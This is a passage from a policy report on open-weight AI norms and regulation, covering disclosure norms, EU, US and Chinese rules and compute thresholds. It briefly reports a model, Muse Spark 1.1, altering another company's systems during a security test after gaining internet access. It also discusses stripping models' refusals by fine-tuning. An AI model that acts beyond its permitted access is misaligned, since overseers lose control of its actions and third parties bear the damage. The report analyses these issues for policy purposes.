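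Interviewees also compared the program to paint or Photoshop, whose makers are not to blame for offensive pictures, and said that deepfakes would exist even without their work. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, asks whether arguments like these are just comforting fictions. The claim that deepfakes would exist anyway is partly right, because other programs did exist. But it doesn't account for how much difference ease of use makes, and the interviewees were proud of making the technology easier to use.

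The leaders did enforce one rule. They refused to help anyone make pornographic deepfakes and banned people who asked. This fitted free-software values well, because freedom 0 lets people run a program but doesn't entitle them to a volunteer's time. The rule was clear, and anyone who needed help had something to lose by breaking it.

The norm held less well when the leaders themselves stood to lose by enforcing it. One leader sometimes saw from crash reports that a user was making pornography, but he chose to overlook it because the reports helped him improve the program. A rival project linked to a pornography site for technical support and apparently faced no penalty, so the norm did not reach everyone in the field either.

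The project's leaders wrote the public statement partly in response to pressure from platforms. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosted its code, had hidden it behind a login page. The leaders also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would remove the login page. They expressed sincere concern about consent too, and the interviews cannot show which motive mattered more. Widder and colleagues caution that they studied one project and relied mainly on what people said about themselves.

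### How software researchers agreed on disclosure

Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells a software company about a flaw privately before publishing it, is a much stronger norm. It took about two decades to develop. In the early 1990s, companies often ignored private reports, and in 1993 frustrated researchers began to publish full details of flaws on the Bugtraq mailing list. This embarrassed companies into fixing the flaws, but it also showed attackers how to exploit them.

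Around 2000, people began to settle on deadlines. A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave companies five working days to reply. CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, decided to publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the company had fixed them. In 2014 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a deadline of 90 days.

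Google enforced the deadline against powerful rivals. In January 2015 it disclosed a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, and Microsoft publicly complained. Google kept the deadline but added up to 14 days for companies whose fix was nearly ready. By early 2020, Project Zero reported that companies were meeting the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it found.

Both sides have reasons to cooperate. The researcher gets credit and often a payment, known as a bug bounty, while the company gets time to protect its customers. If the company does nothing, the researcher can publish the flaw, which punishes the company without going to court. Coordination centres help when the two sides don't know or trust each other. Even this norm has limits, because some researchers still sell flaws to governments or brokers, who may pay more than the software maker does.

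Critics of a model developer can't make a comparable threat. A researcher who discovers that a company skipped worst-case testing can say so, but the company may lose nothing. AI developers could copy the fixed deadline more easily than the threat, by naming the day they will announce their test results.

### Commitments on AI for biology

In October 2023, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held a meeting on AI safety. Five months later, protein designers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries joined the initiative, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and the list had grown to 186 signatories by April 2025. GeekWire reported that the early signers included no researchers from Google DeepMind,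 a leader in the field. Two DeepMind researchers were on the list a year later, so the norm reached beyond its first supporters.

Some of the ten commitments are easier to check than others. Signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. This promise is clear and applies at the point where a computer design becomes a physical substance. They also promise to assess their software and deal with "all meaningful safety and security risks", which leaves each scientist to decide what is meaningful. They agree to report worrying research, but the document names nobody to investigate it and sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

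Epoch AI later compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models from leading companies. An earlier Epoch AI count found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models, so there is little sign of change.

A norm that 97% of developers can ignore without comment has not become standard practice. But these figures do not prove that signatories broke their promises. Many of the models probably pose no serious risk, most of their developers never signed, and some may have made assessments without publishing them.

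The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of life, is an exception. Its developers assessed its risks and left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) out of its training data. NVIDIA lists the same exclusion for the earlier Evo. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that excluding these viruses made Evo 2 worse at predictions about human viruses. The developers gave up some scientific usefulness for safety, which few developers of open language models have done.

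Later tests suggest that leaving out the data gives only partial protection, because further training can restore some of what Arc excluded. This takes some skill and effort, so the exclusion may still stop casual misuse. The protection also depends on other developers showing the same restraint. Epoch AI found that 46% of the models in its database came with their training data, and another developer can include what Arc left out.

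*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends that the field decide together which kinds of data are most open to misuse, instead of leaving each developer to judge alone. It recommends securing only those data and leaving the vast majority easy to obtain. A shared decision to restrict data would address the unilateralist's curse more directly than a pledge does, because a careless developer could not train on data it couldn't get.

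### Why Meta closed its best model and then opened one

Meta had done more than any other American company to make open weights normal. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. At first only selected partners had API access, which Fortune (2026) considered more restrictive than what Meta's closed rivals offered. Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

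The Next Web (2026) offered a commercial explanation for Meta's decision: an open model gives away a company's technical advances while it is trying to catch up with its rivals. Developers who had built on Llama were disappointed. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, understood the decision but hoped Meta would reconsider, and pointed to developers who saw it as a serious loss.

Meta soon started to publish models again. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Meta had trained the Glimmer models on the output of the closed Muse Spark. In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 15 October it released an open model with 816 billion parameters.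 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a model for programming and multi-step tasks.

Disappointed developers may have influenced this return, but Meta had other reasons. Fortune suggested in August that the company wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, reassure investors, and gain political support as an American alternative to Chinese developers. Meta also had an obvious gap in the market to fill. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calculates that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

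Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* argues that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford either policy, which may be why it changed direction so quickly.

Chinese developers also have practical reasons to publish their models. Foreign companies that would never send confidential data to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. American chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to serve the whole world themselves, but other companies can supply the computers if the weights are open. Alibaba can also use free models to attract customers to its cloud business. Some American officials see a less friendly strategy and allege, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, that Chinese companies trained on the output of American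 models. If so, these companies could build similar systems cheaply and release subsidised versions in Western markets.

Companies' reasons for releasing models openly may not last. Moonshot and Alibaba have already put commercial conditions on their largest models, and a company with a clear lead might decide it no longer needs to release its best models openly. Free-software values probably matter to many of the engineers involved, but a company could behave as these have without holding those values.

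Competition tends to protect a norm of publishing models but weaken a norm of waiting to release them. Openness can survive the loss of any one company. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, an article from June 2026, points out that Meta's move in April did not destabilise the field because five other major developers were still publishing. But if five developers withhold a dangerous model and a sixth publishes it, the public still gets the model.

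### Who has paid a price

Meta seems to have lost little by withholding Muse Spark's weights. Some developers lost trust in the company and others moved to competing models, but Meta could win back much of the attention by publishing weights six months later. This makes it hard to separate the penalty for withholding weights from ordinary competition for users.

Developers that skip safety tests seem to face even milder consequences. Nine of the ten developers of popular language models in the survey by Casper and colleagues reported no safety tests after tampering, so a developer can evidently keep its users without reporting such tests. Researchers criticise these omissions, but most users don't choose a model based on its safety report.

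The people who did pay a price mostly depended on an organisation with direct power over them. Microsoft's rules forced its researchers to withdraw WizardLM-2, and the deepfake project lost visibility on Google and GitHub. The table compares the norms by the four questions:

| Norm | Clear? | Followed when costly? | Followed by outsiders? | Price for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing before publishing weights | Partly: no agreed pass mark | Rarely | At least one company has copied it | None visible |
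| No help with pornographic deepfakes | Yes | Partly | Not by a rival project | A ban from the project's forums |
| Coordinated disclosure of software flaws | Yes: a number of days | Usually | Widely | A slow company sees its flaw published |
| Buying DNA only from companies that screen orders | Yes | Unknown | Unknown beyond the signatories | None stated |
| Leaving dangerous viruses out of training data | Partly: developers choose what to exclude | Yes, by Evo 2 | By a few developers | None visible |

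Worst-case testing would be a stronger norm if developers faced consequences for skipping it. Hugging Face could refuse to promote a very capable model, or to offer one-click deployment, until its developer published the results. Large cloud companies could require the same results before selling access. A determined developer could still publish the files on its own website, but it would lose customers and convenience, which matter to the companies that peer criticism has barely affected.

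## Using law to support or replace the norms

Hugging Face and the cloud companies could refuse to serve a developer that skips its tests, but they have little reason to turn away a popular model. A government could make them refuse, or it could require developers to run the tests. In some respects, the European Union, the United States and China all treat open models more leniently than closed ones.

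### How a law acts on a norm

A law can reward people who follow a norm, for example by requiring the government to buy only models whose developers have published worst-case tests. It can make the norm compulsory and punish those who ignore it. It can also define the norm's terms, so that regulators have a fixed meaning for "open source" even while developers disagree about the term.

A law can also displace a norm. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents came to see lateness as something they could buy. An AI company that tests its models out of a sense of duty might likewise cut back to the legal minimum. This risk is smaller for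 open models because there is less voluntary testing to lose. RAND's review found that most model families met none of its criteria for testing.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. It exempts open models from some of these duties and adds further duties for models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models.

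| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
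| Test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents | No | No | Yes |

For a model to count as open source under EU law, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer doesn't have to publish the training code or data, so the model may still not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

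The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are stricter about licences. They exclude models that are only for research or non-commercial use, models whose licences limit the number of users, and models that need a separate commercial licence for some uses. Kimi K3 would therefore not qualify, and GLM-5.3 probably wouldn't either. GLM-5.3-Flash could qualify because it has an ordinary MIT licence. But qualifying mostly spares developers paperwork, much of which a good model card already covers, so Moonshot is unlikely to give up a share of cloud companies' revenue for it.

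The duty to summarise training data may do more for openness than the exemption. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still disclose little about their data, despite years of criticism and transparency scores. Under the Commission's template, a developer must list its largest sources, including the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small companies may list fewer. Outsiders can then see where much of the data came from, though they still can't search the text itself the way they can with Olmo.

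Models with systemic risk lose the exemption because publishing the weights does not make a dangerous ability safer, and it stops the developer from correcting a mistake. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because of its test results or its number of users. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code relies on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model, because open models are hard to monitor after release. It also reports that Mistral had committed to the code.

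Someone who fine-tunes a model usually takes on none of these duties. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model legally counts as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and is then responsible only for the changes. For a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has no duty to test the result. The original developer has to anticipate this alteration, which is a good legal reason for worst-case testing. But someone who turns a model into a high-risk product, such as a program that screens job applicants, must meet the Act's separate rules for such products, whatever the model's licence.

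In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, that mainly delayed the rules for high-risk products and did not change the exemption for open models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge how strictly the Commission will treat open models. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but once the weights are published, such an order would mainly affect hosting platforms and companies that sell access.

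### The gap in the American review

According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of "covered frontier models" before release. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that participating companies may face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster, so the order rewards testing without requiring it.

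Officials showed AI companies the details of the Trump administration's AI framework at a meeting on 4 August but did not publish them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials said at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

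Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the exclusion makes no sense. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the framework, that decision would have exempted the newer model from review, although it could presumably go wrong in the same way and Meta would have had less power to stop it.

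The gap is somewhat smaller in practice. CAISI has agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it has examined Chinese open models on its own initiative. But it tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after the public could download them, too late for a bad result to change the decision to publish.

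The proposal to restrict Chinese open models was a separate matter. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against these restrictions, and MacCarthy believes their campaign also helped keep open models out of the review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the two sides were still negotiating over restrictions on the use of Chinese models in August. In late September, Hedlin (2026) still treated a ban on open models as possible and argued against it in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

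The US government has meanwhile made such models harder to train. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres, together with American laboratories' measures against copying, are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such limits give defenders more time, but they don't give Chinese developers a reason to test their models, because they slow careful and reckless developers equally.

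### China's advice and its draft export controls

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI safety framework in September 2025. The framework warns that flaws in an open model can pass to the models people build on it, and that open models make it easier to train harmful ones. It encourages open-source development and advises developers and communities to pay more attention to security, but there is no penalty for ignoring this advice.

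The export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026 would be binding. They are part of a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with it. The magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests for large models. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if any one of them applied:

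- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The controls would still have little effect on the open models in this group, because the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0.

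New open releases containing restricted technology would need a licence, but China's commerce ministry promises to grant it automatically and almost immediately. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. The ministry is more concerned about companies that transfer unpublished technology abroad or install restricted models on foreign computers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, so the draft is milder than it might have been.

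The notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), already requires exporters to register a transfer of any listed technology before it happens, and this requirement applies until the final list takes effect. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration also covered some models it had yet to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November.

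The draft supports the norm of publishing, because it treats an open release more leniently than a private transfer of the same technology. It does little for the norm of testing, since the registration form covers the technology's recipient, purpose and value. But the draft does give the Chinese government a point before publication when it could stop a release or, in future, ask for test results.

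### What a threshold would catch

MacCarthy and Amodei want governments to test highly capable models whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The law would need a way to identify such models, and computing power is the easiest thing to count. A common estimate is

calculations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment and *D* is the number of fragments in its training data. The model needs about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from it. For five open models, this gives:

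| Model | Parameters used | Word fragments | Calculations | Above the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No |
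| StarCoder's base model | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | No |

None of them reaches the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in China's draft, and the volunteer and public projects are also well below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. StarCoder's base model cost just under $1 million to train, and at the same price per calculation, a developer would need about $100 million to reach the European threshold. Better chips have since lowered that price, so a threshold fixed in 2024 will gradually cover smaller organisations unless it is raised.

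The table also shows how a count of calculations can go wrong. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and R1 was better at mathematics and programming than Llama 3.1 405B, yet only Llama is above the line. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the same base model, so their original training took the same amount of computing. The later training that made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking might add very little to the count.

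A threshold based on test results would separate those two. Suppose a law required a full review for any model that scored above 50% on ExploitBench with its refusals removed. On the published scores, GLM-5.3 (54.4%) would need a review, while Kimi K3 (32%) and GLM-5.2 (24.4%) would not. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold, and its score depends on how hard the tester tries. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models get a short test, and its results to decide which get a long one.

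Either kind of threshold would miss the image models used for sexual deepfakes, because they are small and cheap. Duties on hosting platforms and laws against specific abuses suit deepfakes better. Biology models would need their own threshold, because they can be dangerous in one narrow field while scoring nothing on a hacking test.

### Whether mandatory testing would shut out small developers

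A high threshold would exempt most volunteers, including those who fine-tune leading models, as long as the law followed the EU in counting only very large modifications. The burden would fall on companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and the American start-up Reflection AI, which train models near the frontier. They have much less money than OpenAI or Google, so they would find it harder to pay for the tests and cope with a month's delay.

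Governments could relieve small companies of much of the burden of safety testing by running the tests themselves. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot put it online. If the state pays for the tests and works to a deadline, a small company gives up some time and control but doesn't need a large safety department.

Developers have better reason to worry about who sets the pass mark. The White House has kept its framework secret, and a government could use vague criteria to hold back foreign rivals or favour companies it likes. MacCarthy describes the review as "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to cooperate may fear export controls. Publishing the pass mark and the results, and giving developers a right of appeal, would make abuse harder. Without these safeguards, a government could use mandatory testing to put pressure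 on open-model developers as payment companies did on Civitai, and developers would have less chance of finding an alternative.

A practical objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or by training another model on its output. This reply is weak because both methods take more work, and the developer can notice and close the account. Worst-case testing is a better answer because the tester removes the model's refusals first.

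MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. The journalist Tony Peng argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, because everyone else could download a copy within minutes. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that if guns were banned, only outlaws would have them. He points out that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, both of which American law can reach. The comparison is imperfect because copying a file is free, unlike making a gun. But MacCarthy is largely right about the biggest models. Few people could run Kimi K3 on their own machines, so pressure on hosts would stop most users, though it would do much less to stop people from using a model that fits on a laptop.

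Hedlin would rely on rewards instead. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers, paid only once their open models meet set standards of performance and safety. Agencies that need to adapt and host their own models would also give preference to secure American ones. This would attract small laboratories rather than deter them, and it would give safety tests a commercial value, which peer criticism has never done. But a single developer that didn't want the money could still undermine the plan by publishing an untested model.

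No single country can close that gap. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to pass the tests, partly to give the US government something to bargain with. Hedlin thinks China would take proposed limits on open models more seriously if the United States had leading open models that the limits would also cover. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.
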